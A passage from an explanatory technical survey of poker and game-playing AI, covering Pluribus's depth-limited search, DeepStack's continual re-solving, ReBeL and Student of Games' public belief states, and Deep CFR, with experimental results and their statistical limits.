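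Pluribus applies this idea to poker with four continuation strategies: the blueprint itself, and three versions that multiply the probability of folding, calling or raising by five and then rescale the probabilities. Where the search stops, each player still in the hand picks one of the four, or a mixture, without seeing what the others pick. Players must make the same pick in all situations they cannot tell apart, because otherwise the search would let opponents react to cards they cannot see. The program estimates the payoff by playing out the hand with the chosen strategies.

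CFR treats these picks as ordinary actions. If the searching player's policy is unbalanced, the simulated opponents learn to pick whichever continuation exploits it, and the policy has to adjust. The opponents can adapt only in ways that the four strategies allow, but this still leaves many combinations, because players choose separately at each stopping point they can distinguish. For example, ten strategies and 100 such points would give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

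Brown and colleagues introduced the method in their 2018 paper on depth-limited solving, with a two-player program called Modicum. They proved that with enough continuation strategies, and accurate values for them, the search finds part of an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. They also tested Modicum with and without the extra continuations, against two leading programs that did not search. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

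| Version of Modicum (results in mbb/g) | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Most of the improvement against Baby Tartanian8 came from searching at all, but the extra continuations turned a narrow loss into a narrow win. Against Slumbot, the difference between the two kinds of search was too small to distinguish from noise. A test in a smaller game gives clearer evidence that the extra continuations help. When an opponent bet an unexpected size, searching with one value per stopping point left the program more exploitable than rounding the bet did. With 16 values, the program was almost as hard to exploit as if the blueprint had included that bet.

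Modicum's developers also tried the method with a small neural network trained to predict four values for each position, one per continuation, but that version lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 mbb/g. Pluribus estimated these values by playing hands out instead.

In Modicum, only the opponent could choose a continuation, which made the program too cautious. Pluribus let every player choose one, including itself. It also worked out a policy for every hand it could be holding before acting on its actual hand, so that bluffs balanced its bets with strong hands.

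Pluribus's search was still "unsafe" in the sense described for Libratus, because it assumed that opponents had been playing as Pluribus would have. To reduce the risk, each search started from the beginning of the current betting round and allowed for opponents having played differently since then.

Brown and colleagues describe two drawbacks of the approach in the paper on their later program ReBeL. Training does not use search, so the blueprint has to be strong without it, and search requires more computation as the number of continuations grows.

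### The two experiments of 2019

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals split $50,000 based on their results and knew each other only by aliases.

In the other experiment, one professional at a time played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each received $2,000 for playing, and whichever did better received another $2,000. Facebook AI's announcement of Pluribus (2019) adds a third player, Linus Loeliger, who finished too late to be included in the paper. Many consider him the best in the world at this form of the game.

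| Format | Human players | Hands | Pluribus's margin (mbb/g) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 13 professionals in rotation | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 |
| One human, five copies | Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 |
| One human, five copies | Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| One human, five copies | Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

Ten thousand hands is very few for poker, so the experiments used a method called AIVAT to remove some of the luck. If Pluribus receives strong cards, AIVAT subtracts roughly what such cards should win. The probability that Pluribus would choose each action is also known, both for the cards it held and for others it could have held, so AIVAT can average over those possibilities too. These corrections do not bias the result and cut its variance by a factor of about nine. Without them, the standard error in the main experiment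 would have been around 75 mbb/g, larger than the margin.

Even with AIVAT, the result is only just significant. Brown and Sandholm report a *p*-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, and a 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/g. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised the margin from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/g. Elias and Ferguson together lost 32.7 mbb/g, with a standard error of 14.9 and a *p*-value of 0.014. Loeliger's result is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even.

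A profit at a six-player table also doesn't show that Pluribus was better than each of its opponents, because most of the money could have come from the weakest. The humans' individual results are very noisy because AIVAT's main corrections require a player's action probabilities, which nobody knows for humans. The professional who played the most hands, 9,121, finished ahead by 142 mbb/g with a standard error of 86. Brown and Sandholm say nobody can draw meaningful conclusions about individual players from these figures.

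The conditions were not ideal for the humans. The organizers asked them to play four tables at once and later allowed up to six, though they set no time limit on decisions. The players also had less opportunity to find weaknesses than the four professionals who played 120,000 hands against Libratus. But Pluribus never changed its strategy during the match, and its results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days.

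When one human plays five copies of Pluribus, only the human might play in ways that Pluribus did not meet in self-play, so the conditions are close to those of training. Playing one Pluribus against five humans is the harder test of equilibrium selection, because none of the other players learned the game alongside it. The evidence that Pluribus can handle unfamiliar opponents therefore comes mainly from its win rate of 47.7 mbb/g against five humans.

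No one has directly tested which parts of Pluribus mattered. Brown and Sandholm say measuring each improvement against humans would have cost too much. They published pseudocode but kept the program private because people play poker for money.

### Why self-play was good enough

Facebook AI's explanation is that in poker "there is limited opportunity for players to communicate and collude". Poker's rules forbid collusion, and the organizers also told the professionals not to collude. Players can't make offers or promises during a hand, and what one player wins must come from the others. Facebook AI adds that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

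Six-player hands also tend to lose players quickly, because good players fold most of the cards they are dealt at the first opportunity. Once two players remain, they are competing for a fixed amount of money, so the two-player theory applies again to the rest of the hand, provided that the program has the right probabilities for what each may be holding.

MacQueen and Wright (2023) prove a formal version of this intuition in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Their theorem applies when a game is close to a collection of separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players, and any equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium in every one of those two-player games. In such a game, a policy learned by regret-minimizing self-play can do only a limited amount worse against new opponents than it did in training.

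The second condition matters, as their three-player example shows. Players 1 and 2 can attack each other or attack player 0, who can defend or relax. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes. If only one of them attacked player 0 instead, it would gain a point from player 0 and lose one to the other attacker, so neither has a reason to switch alone. If both switch, each gains a point and player 0 loses two. Defending would have prevented this loss, but player 0 has no reason to learn to defend through self-play against opponents who attack each other, because defending and relaxing both score zero against them.

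MacQueen and Wright ran regret-minimizing self-play on Leduc poker, a much smaller game than hold'em. Their results suggest that self-play settles on strategies for which the game looks like a set of separate two-player contests. This fits Pluribus's results, though nobody has shown that the theorem's conditions hold in six-player hold'em. Pluribus's matches also did not test the danger in the three-player example, because the professionals were told not to team up against the program.

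## DeepStack: a value network that takes beliefs as input

Pluribus could stop a search early because its designers let players choose among four ready-made continuations. An older program, DeepStack, stopped early by using a neural network to estimate the value of the rest of the hand, a method much closer to AlphaZero's. Researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague built DeepStack for two-player no-limit hold'em. It finished its matches against professionals in December 2016, a month before Libratus began its own.

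### A value for every hand

AlphaZero's network takes a position as input and returns one value. In poker, the value of a hand also depends on what the players believe. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a player who holds the second-strongest hand while the opponent holds the third-strongest. The hand is worth a lot if the player knows this, but a player who thinks the opponent has something stronger may fold and lose.

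The value network in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) therefore takes the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges as input. A range gives the probability of each of the 1,326 two-card hands a player may hold, given the play so far. For each player, the network outputs a value for every possible hand. These are counterfactual values, as in counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).

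Rock-paper-scissors with double stakes on scissors shows what such a function does. After the first player's hidden choice, that player's "hand" is rock, paper or scissors, and the range is the probability of each. The value function assumes that the second player replies as well as possible to the range:

| First player's range (rock/paper/scissors) | Best reply | Value of rock | Value of paper | Value of scissors | Average |
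|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/40/10 | Paper | −1 | 0 | +2 | −0.3 |
| 41/40/19 | Paper | −1 | 0 | +2 | −0.03 |
| 40/39/21 | Rock | 0 | +1 | −2 | −0.03 |
| 40/30/30 | Rock | 0 | +1 | −2 | −0.3 |

A one-step search can now find the right policy. If CFR tries a policy with too much rock, rock's value falls to −1 and the regrets shift play toward other moves. Over many iterations, the average policy approaches 40/40/20. In the earlier example, the values were fixed at zero, so the search had no basis for correcting its policy. The drawback is that the program must query the value function again on every iteration, because the ranges keep changing.

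The middle rows also show why such a function is hard to learn. The two ranges are almost the same, yet the value of scissors jumps from +2 to −2. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports the same jumps in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. They occur only where the best reply changes, and the average value barely moves.

Two ranges are enough to describe the hidden cards because each player's choices depend only on that player's own hand. Together they contain 2,652 probabilities, compared with 1.6 million if every way to deal two hands had its own. DeepStack compressed the ranges further by sorting hands into 1,000 buckets based partly on the public cards. This gave the network 2,001 inputs, 1,000 for each player's range plus the pot size. The network had seven hidden layers of 500 units, and a final step adjusted its outputs so that one player's expected gain equalled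 the other's expected loss.

DeepStack also used these buckets for the final betting round when it searched ahead from the third. It still distinguished every hand in the round it was playing, but the buckets probably made it somewhat less accurate. Hopner and Loza Mencía (2018), in *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, trained similar networks on 240,000 solved situations and tested them on another 60,000. Giving the network individual hands instead of buckets halved its error on the test situations.

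### Continual re-solving

DeepStack worked out its strategy afresh at every decision, without a blueprint like the one Libratus used. It relied on an idea that Burch, Johanson and Bowling had developed partly to save memory. In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013), they showed that a program can throw away its strategy for the rest of a game and later rebuild one that is just as safe, keeping only its own range and the value the opponent could get with each possible hand.

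Suppose the second player in the double-stakes game has worked out the 40/40/20 policy and then forgets it, keeping only a note that the first player earns 0 with rock, 0 with paper and 0 with scissors. Replying with rock every time would give the first player 0, 1 and −2, and the 1 is over the limit. The only policy that keeps all three values at or below zero is 40/40/20, so the note is enough to recover it. (The second player has nothing to hide here. In poker, the program also needs its own range, because the opponent's earnings depend on what the program may be holding.)

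Moravčík and colleagues call their version continual re-solving. DeepStack keeps the two lists, solves the next part of the hand from them, acts, and discards the strategy. At the start of a hand, its range is uniform, and the opponent's values come from a solution computed at the beginning of the game. The lists then change as follows.

When DeepStack acts, it replaces the opponent's values with the ones its latest solution gives for the chosen action. It also updates its own range by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose it is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and it always bets the strong hand but bets the weak one a fifth of the time. After a bet, the probability that it holds the strong hand rises to 5/6.

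When the dealer turns up a card, DeepStack takes the opponent's values for that card from the same solution and removes the hands that the card makes impossible.

When the opponent acts, neither list changes. Each stored value is what the opponent could get with that hand by choosing the best available action. The action the opponent actually takes can't be worth more than that, so the stored value is still a valid upper limit, and an opponent who chooses a worse action gives up money. DeepStack therefore never has to round a bet to a size it has already analyzed, and it starts the next solution from the actual pot.

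DeepStack doesn't have to track the opponent's range either, although its network takes that range as input. Inferring the range from the opponent's bets would be unsafe in the sense described for Libratus. Instead, each re-solve starts with the imaginary opponent from safe subgame solving, who is dealt a random hand and can play on or take the stored value. As CFR runs, this opponent's strategy shifts toward playing only the hands worth playing, and those hands form the range that the search passes to the network.

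In the first two betting rounds, the search stops when the next shared cards appear, and the network supplies the values. From the third round on, the search runs to the end of the hand.

### The guarantee, and what voids it

Moravčík and colleagues prove that this method can get as close to equilibrium as desired. If the value function's error is less than ε and each re-solve uses *T* iterations of CFR, then

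exploitability < *k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. A better network reduces the first term and more computation reduces the second. The full proof also covers a series of decisions. After *d* re-solves the limit is (*d* + 1)*k*/√*T* + (2*d* + 1)*j*ε, with *k* and *j* again constants, so the errors add up from one decision to the next but do not multiply.

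This result describes what happens with enough computation and a good enough network, but it gives no useful figure for DeepStack itself. In the proof, *k* grows in proportion to the number of decision points in the search. With about ten million decision points and 1,000 iterations, the limit is far higher than the most a player could lose.

The theorem also requires the search to consider every legal bet, and a player can have almost 20,000 options. DeepStack's search considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. This let each search finish in under five seconds on one graphics card, but it means the guarantee no longer holds. If the opponent could earn more with a bet that the search left out, the stored values are too low, and the next re-solve starts from limits that may be impossible to meet.

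To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Moravčík and colleagues solved 100 random final-round situations with different sets of bets and compared the values with those from a more thorough solution. With nine bet sizes, the total error across all hands was 18 mbb/g. Allowing only a pot-sized bet and all-in raised the error to 26 but made the search tree nine times smaller. Replacing the pot-sized bet with a half-pot bet raised the error to 58, so the choice of sizes mattered more than the number of sizes.

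DeepStack departed from the theory in two other ways. The proof uses the values an opponent would get from a best response, while DeepStack stored the values from its own simulated opponent. In early tests on smaller games, this generally produced less exploitable strategies. DeepStack also used an estimate of the opponent's range to speed up its first search in each round. When it was first to act, the guarantee no longer held if that estimate was wrong.

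### Training on random situations

CFR tries many bad policies on the way to a good one, so the network has to give sensible values even for ranges that no competent player would have. The DeepStack team therefore trained it on random ranges. To generate each range, they sorted the possible hands by strength, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, and divided the probability between the halves at random. They repeated this within each half until every hand had a share. The public cards were also random, and the pot sizes roughly matched those in games between older programs.

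The team generated 10 million of these situations for the turn, when the fourth shared card appears. They solved each one with 1,000 iterations of a CFR variant, which took more than 175 years of processor-core time in total. Each solution supplied a target value for every hand of both players. Working backwards through the game, they then solved 1 million situations for the flop, when the first three shared cards appear, using the finished turn network to estimate values wherever the search stopped. A third network, for the first betting round, learned from the flop network's values averaged over all 22,100 possible flops.

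The flop network had an average error of 0.008 on its training examples and 0.034 on new ones, on a scale based on the size of the pot. The large gap suggests that a million examples were too few. When Zarick and colleagues trained a network of the same design on 5 million more thoroughly solved flop situations, the error on new ones fell to 0.011.

DeepStack used self-play only within each solution, where CFR controlled both sides. Its network never learned from games the program had played, so its training lacked AlphaZero's loop, in which a better program also produces better training positions. ReBeL and Student of Games later trained on situations from their own play. DeepStack resembles AlphaZero mainly in how it plays, with a search that stops early and a learned value function that estimates the rest.

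### The study of 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 self-described professional players from 17 countries. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, at up to four tables at once. The top three finishers received 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

They played 44,852 hands in total, and DeepStack won 492 mbb/g, with a 95% interval of ±220. After correcting for luck with AIVAT, a method later used for Pluribus, the margin was 486 ± 40. Only 11 players completed all 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. DeepStack beat those 11 by 394 mbb/g on average, and its lead over 10 of them was statistically significant.

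The exception was Martin Sturc, whom DeepStack beat by a luck-corrected estimate of 70 ± 119 mbb/g. In actual chips, Sturc finished ahead by 515 ± 575 mbb/g. Three thousand hands are far too few to judge one player without correcting for luck.

### How good were the opponents?

Brown and Sandholm objected in their Libratus paper that these professionals, unlike the four who played Libratus, did not specialise in the two-player game. DeepStack's results support the objection. Two of the 11 finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/g, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. Zarick and colleagues studied the published hands and found that many of the players strayed far from what professionals consider sound strategy. The prizes may have contributed to the weak play, since a player with no chance of finishing in the top three had no money at stake.

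DeepStack's 486 mbb/g therefore can't be compared directly with Libratus's 147, because the two faced different opposition. The five finishers who did best against DeepStack lost between 70 and 207 mbb/g, which is closer to Libratus's margin, but choosing players by their results makes DeepStack look weaker than it was. The study is strong evidence that DeepStack could beat typical professionals who had not specialised in this game, but it doesn't show whether DeepStack would have beaten the specialists.

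Brown and Sandholm also pointed out that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs. Moravčík and colleagues had relied on a different test, in which a simple program built to exploit its opponents won heavily against older programs but lost to DeepStack. In 2020 Zarick and colleagues, with Brown as a co-author, rebuilt DeepStack and played it against Slumbot, a leading program that does not search. The copy lost by 63 mbb/g over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 40, so the loss could be bad luck. The copy also handled the third betting round differently, because the original team had not published all the details. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with DeepStack being much stronger than earlier programs.

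The same researchers then built Supremus, which kept DeepStack's basic design and network size but used more training situations, more bet sizes, a faster solver and an added network for the final betting round. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g, with a standard error of 44. The weakness therefore lay in how fully the original team had developed the method rather than in the method itself, although the test does not show which improvement mattered most. Schmid reports that Doug Polk, one of the professionals who beat Claudico in 2015, used Supremus to prepare for a match against Daniel Negreanu and won about $1.2 million.

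GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that also combines deep learning with strategies computed during play, beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/g over 150,000 hands in 2022. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), the company's own paper, describes GTO Wizard AI as the strongest program for no-limit hold'em.

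## ReBeL and Student of Games: self-play and search over public beliefs

Two later programs combined a value network like DeepStack's with a self-play loop, which DeepStack's training had lacked. Noam Brown's group at Facebook AI introduced ReBeL in 2020, and a DeepMind team that included several of DeepStack's developers introduced Student of Games a year later. Both rely on converting a game with hidden cards into one in which nothing is hidden.

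### A game with a referee

Brown and colleagues explain the conversion with a simple card game. Each player privately receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise on each turn. Now suppose only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each card they might hold. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card.

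Both players now have the same information. They hear every announcement and see every action, so they can update the probability of each card by Bayes' rule, as DeepStack did for its own range.

A position in this game is a public belief state, which combines what all players have seen with the probability of each player's possible private information. Here it includes 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. An "action" consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of a card and a choice.

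Real poker players don't announce their policies, but Brown and colleagues assume in the calculation that each player already knows the other's, so announcing them would add no information.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique value. Its probabilities specify how to deal the hidden cards, so the rest of the hand is a complete game in itself, and all equilibria of such a game have the same value. The public cards and bets alone don't determine a value, because they don't specify how likely each hidden hand is. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that giving the network one player's private card wouldn't fix this, because the opponent can't see that card and so can't respond to it.

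In rock-paper-scissors with stakes doubled whenever either player picks scissors, the public belief state after the first player's hidden choice consists of the probabilities *r*, *p* and *s* that the choice was rock, paper or scissors. Its value to the first player is the lowest of *p* − 2*s*, 2*s* − *r* and 2*r* − 2*p*, which are the first player's expected payoffs if the second player replies with rock, paper or scissors, respectively.

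There are far too many possible sets of 156 probabilities for a program to compare every announcement by its value, as a chess program compares moves. ReBeL therefore searches with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), using a value for each private hand. Brown and colleagues prove that these hand values are slopes of the overall value function, so each gives the effect of holding that hand more often. At 50/40/10, for example, the lowest of the three expressions is 2*s* − *r*. Its slopes are −1 for rock, 0 for paper and +2 for scissors, which are the values that a DeepStack-style network should output there.

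### ReBeL's training loop

ReBeL begins each training game at a public belief state in which every hand is equally likely. It builds a tree of the possible play up to the end of the betting round and runs CFR on it. In every iteration, the value network estimates each hand's value at the edge of the tree. When the search ends, ReBeL averages the hand values at the state where the search began over all iterations and uses them as a training example for the network.

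ReBeL then picks one iteration at random, follows that iteration's policy to the edge of the tree, and starts a new search from the public belief state it reaches. It repeats this until the hand is over. To add variety, one of the players acts at random with a probability of 25% at each decision.

Like DeepStack's random ranges, the random choice of iteration prepares the network for the unusual beliefs that arise during a search.

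AlphaZero's value targets are the results of finished games, while ReBeL's come from searches that partly depend on the network's own estimates. But in the last betting round, the search reaches the end of the hand, where the rules determine the payoffs. Accurate values can spread backwards from there through the earlier rounds. Brown and colleagues prove that with an idealized value function that memorizes every result, the error after training is at most *C*/√*T*, where *T* is the number of CFR iterations per search and *C* depends on the game. A second network can learn the searches' policies to give later searches a better starting point.

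ReBeL needed less knowledge of poker than DeepStack did. It did not sort hands into buckets, and it used one value network for the whole game. Its designers still chose a small set of bet sizes for training.

### Random beliefs against self-play beliefs

Brown and colleagues tested how much self-play mattered in turn endgame hold'em, a version of no-limit hold'em in which both players automatically call in the first two betting rounds. They could calculate exploitability exactly for one set of shared cards. ReBeL with a value network trained by self-play was about as hard to exploit as a policy from 125 iterations of CFR on the full game. Leading poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. A network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random.

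DeepStack's network had learned from random ranges, but with the help of buckets and a procedure that took hand strength into account. The experiment therefore shows that self-play can replace this hand-built knowledge, but not that training on generated situations has to fail. Supremus, the improved version of DeepStack, beat Slumbot by much more than ReBeL did.

### Playing an opponent who announces nothing

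During training, ReBeL controls both players and has access to both policies. Against a real opponent, it lacks the opponent's policy, so it can't calculate the true public belief state.

The obvious solution is the unsafe one described for Libratus, which is to assume that the opponent plays as ReBeL's own search recommends. Suppose ReBeL is the second player in the double-stakes game, and its search gives the first player a nearly perfect policy of 40.01% rock, 40% paper and 19.99% scissors. ReBeL's best reply is to play paper every time. An opponent who anticipates this can play scissors and win two points a game.

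Even an exact solution to the converted game would not fix the problem. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the conversion itself, in which players announce their strategies to a referee. If the first player announces 40/40/20, every reply earns zero on average, so the second player can always reply with rock and still be in equilibrium. In the real game, the first player could then switch to paper and win every time. The conversion preserves the value of the game, but a solution to the converted game can be as exploitable as possible in the original.

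ReBeL avoids this by using the same procedure in play as in training. It runs the search, picks an iteration at random, plays that iteration's policy, and assumes that the opponent is playing it too. This works because choosing one of *T* policies at random and sticking to it is equivalent to playing their average, which approaches equilibrium.

In the double-stakes game, suppose CFR adjusts the first player's policy from a uniform start, while the second player makes the best reply in each iteration. The first three replies are rock, scissors and paper. An opponent who knew which reply to expect could easily beat it, but the opponent can't know which iteration ReBeL has drawn.

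Over many iterations, the mixture of replies approaches 40/40/20, just as the average policy does in ordinary CFR.

Brown and colleagues prove that playing the policy from a randomly chosen search iteration keeps ReBeL close to equilibrium if the value network is accurate and the search runs for enough iterations. ReBeL could choose a poor early policy, but Linear CFR, the variant that Pluribus also used, gives those policies little weight.

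Sokota and colleagues point out that ReBeL has to use the same number of iterations in play as in training, and has to follow the chosen policy to the edge of the search tree without searching again. They propose adding a small bonus for randomness to each player's payoff instead. The bonus makes the equilibrium unique, so a solution to the converted game also solves the original game with the same bonus. Gradually shrinking the bonus brought exploitability to zero in the double-stakes game, but they tested the idea only in very small games.

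The poker version of ReBeL also relied on a shortcut that Brown and colleagues had not proved sound, in a variant of CFR that takes beliefs from the average policy so far. It beat the older program Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/g (standard error 4). An otherwise identical version that used the standard method, which the proof covers, lost to it by 10 mbb/g (standard error 3).

### ReBeL's results

Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus, played 7,500 hands against ReBeL from home. After correction for luck, he lost 165 ± 69 mbb/g, where 69 is one standard deviation of the estimate. The 95% interval is roughly 30 to 300, so ReBeL was very probably the better player, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

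Kim's pay per hand rose or fell by five cents for each big blind won or lost per hundred hands, with a minimum of 75 cents. A loss of 50 mbb/g would reduce it to that minimum. Kim did not know the corrected score during the match, so it is unclear how these terms affected motivation.

Kim had lost to Libratus by a smaller margin, but that result was so uncertain that the difference could easily be luck. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by far more than ReBeL did. ReBeL's main advantage was that it needed less poker knowledge and less time. It never took more than five seconds per decision, and it could handle different stack sizes without retraining. Brown and colleagues kept the poker code private partly because people could use it to cheat.

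ReBeL also played Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and make rising claims about how many dice show a given face, until someone challenges. In three small versions, ReBeL's exploitability was between 0.015 and 0.024, while CFR run on the whole game with the same number of iterations (1,024) reached 0.002 or less. ReBeL therefore came close to equilibrium in a second game, though tabular CFR did better on these versions, which were small enough to store in a table.

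### Student of Games and its growing tree

ReBeL builds its whole search tree at once. This is practical in poker with a few bet sizes, but not in Go, where a player may have 250 legal moves. Student of Games uses growing-tree CFR, which starts from a small tree and alternates between two steps.

Student of Games first runs CFR on the current tree, using a network to estimate values where the tree ends. To expand the tree, it samples a possible hidden situation from the current beliefs and follows a path down from it, choosing moves from an equal mixture of AlphaZero's selection rule and CFR's average policy. In games with hidden information, it adds every move at the end of the path, because a good policy may have to mix several. It adds only the most promising move in chess and Go, where a single best move is enough.

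Student of Games stays safe against an unknown opponent with a more general form of DeepStack's re-solving. It can therefore search for longer in play than in training, which ReBeL can't. In chess it trained with 400 simulations per search and played with up to 60,000. Schmid and colleagues prove that

exploitability ≤ (5*D* + 2)(*F*ε + *NU*√(*A*/*T*))

where *D* is the number of re-solves in a game, ε is the error of the value estimates and *T* is the number of iterations. *F* and *N* measure the size of the tree's edge and interior, *A* is the largest number of actions available, and *U* is the largest possible difference in value. As with DeepStack's guarantee, errors add up over a game without multiplying, but the limit is too loose to show how well the program plays in practice.

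Schmid and colleagues call the training method sound self-play. The program plays whole games against itself, searching at every decision and re-solving so that successive searches belong to the same equilibrium. It queues some of the public belief states that the network evaluated during these searches, and a separate process solves them with new searches to produce value targets. Some of the states evaluated in the new searches join the queue too, so the network also learns about situations that never arose in the games. In Go, the value targets were instead the final results of games, as in AlphaZero.

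### Four games, and the price of generality

Schmid and colleagues trained the program separately for each of four games, of which Scotland Yard was the new one. One player, Mr. X, moves secretly around a map of London with 199 stations, while detectives try to catch him within 24 rounds. They see what kind of transport he takes for each move but his position only in certain rounds. In poker the hidden information comes from the deal, but in Scotland Yard it also depends on the players' moves.

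| Game | Opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | Slumbot | Won 7 ± 3 mbb/g over 3.1 million hands |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, with 10 million simulations per search | Won 55% of 2,000 games |
| Chess | AlphaZero, with 60,000 simulations per search | Rated 172 Elo points lower |
| Go | AlphaZero, with 8,000 simulations per search | Won 2 of 400 games |

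The Scotland Yard result is the best of these. Student of Games used only 400 simulations per search, and PimBot, previously the strongest program, was no stronger with ten million simulations than with one million. Schmid and colleagues did not test their program against people, so how it compares with human players is unknown.

In chess, Student of Games was rated 172 points below AlphaZero, which gives it an expected score of about 27% against AlphaZero. It was slightly stronger than the chess engine Stockfish with four processor threads and one second per move, but weaker than Stockfish with 16 threads and four seconds per move.

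The gap in Go was much larger. Student of Games used 16,000 simulations per search in the 400-game match, twice as many as AlphaZero, and still lost almost every game. Schmid and colleagues estimated that it played at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional. The two programs trained with similar computing resources, yet AlphaZero was already stronger after an eighth of its training steps.

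Schmid and colleagues call this difference "the price of SoG's generality" and suggest that AlphaZero's tree search is more efficient when nothing is hidden. A plausible reason is that AlphaZero updates one path through the tree per simulation, while CFR goes back over the entire tree in each iteration, so CFR's running time grows with the square of the number of iterations. Student of Games also discards its tree after every move, while AlphaZero reuses its earlier search. No experiment separated the effects of these two differences.

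Poker shows a similar pattern. These margins come from separate experiments, with one standard error:

| Program | Margin over Slumbot (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Supremus | 176 ± 44 |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 |
| Modicum | 11 ± 5 |
| Student of Games | 7 ± 3 |

Schmid and colleagues describe their ± 3 as a standard error in one place and a 95% interval in another, but the win is statistically significant either way. Besides folding and calling, Student of Games considered only one bet size in each hand, which may partly explain its small margin.

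Using AlphaZero's kind of search in every game would have been simpler. It is better than CFR where everything is visible, but it is a poor substitute even in a tiny poker game. Schmid and colleagues tested a version of it in Leduc, a poker game with six cards. This version sampled the opponent's hidden card anew for each simulation and then searched much as in chess, but without a neural network. Even with 10,000 simulations per decision and the best settings they found, its exploitability was 465 mbb/g. Student of Games became less exploitable in the same game with more training and more search.

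### Every private state on a list

ReBeL and Student of Games are both limited by having to list every private state consistent with the public information. The list has 1,326 hands for each player in hold'em and 199 stations for Mr. X in Scotland Yard. Brown and colleagues name Recon Chess, a chess variant in which players see little of the opponent's position, as a game where the list would be far too long.

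The list has to include possibilities that the player knows to be false. Suppose two players each roll one die in the open and one in secret. A player who has seen their own hidden die knows that only six combinations of hidden dice are possible. The search must still cover all 36, because the opponent's decisions depend on everything the player might have rolled.

*History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023) shows that a program can efficiently list the histories consistent with the public information only if their number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the game. Hold'em meets this condition because each player has only two private cards. The number grows exponentially with hand size, and can exceed 10⁶¹ in the card game Oh Hell with a full deck. In some games, finding even one history that fits the public information is computationally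 intractable.

Schmid and colleagues suggest sampling possible states instead of listing them all. Solinas and colleagues did this for Oh Hell by starting from one possible deal and repeatedly exchanging cards between hands in ways that fit the play so far. In a position with 544,320 possible histories, 400 samples gave a good estimate of the value. They tested only how well sampling estimates values for fixed policies, not whether it improves play.

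Another option is to list only part of the hidden information. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) adapted Student of Games to two-player Pokémon battles in which each side secretly picks four of its six Pokémon. Each Pokémon's stats are also hidden and can be allocated in about ten million ways. The program lists all 15 selections the opponent could have made, but considers only a few likely stat allocations for each Pokémon. It also assumes that the opponent knows the program's hidden information, which makes its play more cautious but means it has to track only the opponent's. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against people online and at its peak ranked among the top 500 players of that format. Without search, its policy network lost even to a simple search program.

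## Deep CFR and Stratego: hidden information too large to enumerate

All the poker programs described so far used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), and the later ones also kept a list of the hands each player might hold. In the board game Stratego, a similar list would have more than 10³³ entries. Researchers first tried to extend CFR by replacing its tables with neural networks. Later they dropped both the regrets and the lists, and in 2025 a program that cost less than $8,000 to train beat the most decorated Stratego player in history. Its success raises the question of whether the poker programs needed CFR.

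### Regret tables replaced by networks

Tabular CFR stores a cumulative regret for every action at every decision point. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), Brown, Lerer and colleagues trained a network to estimate those regrets instead. The network can generalize between similar situations, so researchers don't have to sort hands into buckets first.

In each iteration, the program samples many hands as Libratus did for its blueprint, with one player trying every action. For each action it calculates an advantage, which is what the action earned minus the average under the current policy. It stores these advantages in a memory with the iteration number *t*, then trains a new network *V* from random weights to minimize

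*L*(θ) = E[ *t* Σ_a (*r*ᵗ(*a*) − *V*(*I*, *a* | θ))² ]

Here *I* is the decision point, *r*ᵗ(*a*) is the stored advantage, E is the average over the memory, and the factor *t* is the weighting from Linear CFR. A network trained on squared errors learns the average of its targets. That average is proportional to the total regret, and regret matching uses only the proportions, so the network can replace the table.

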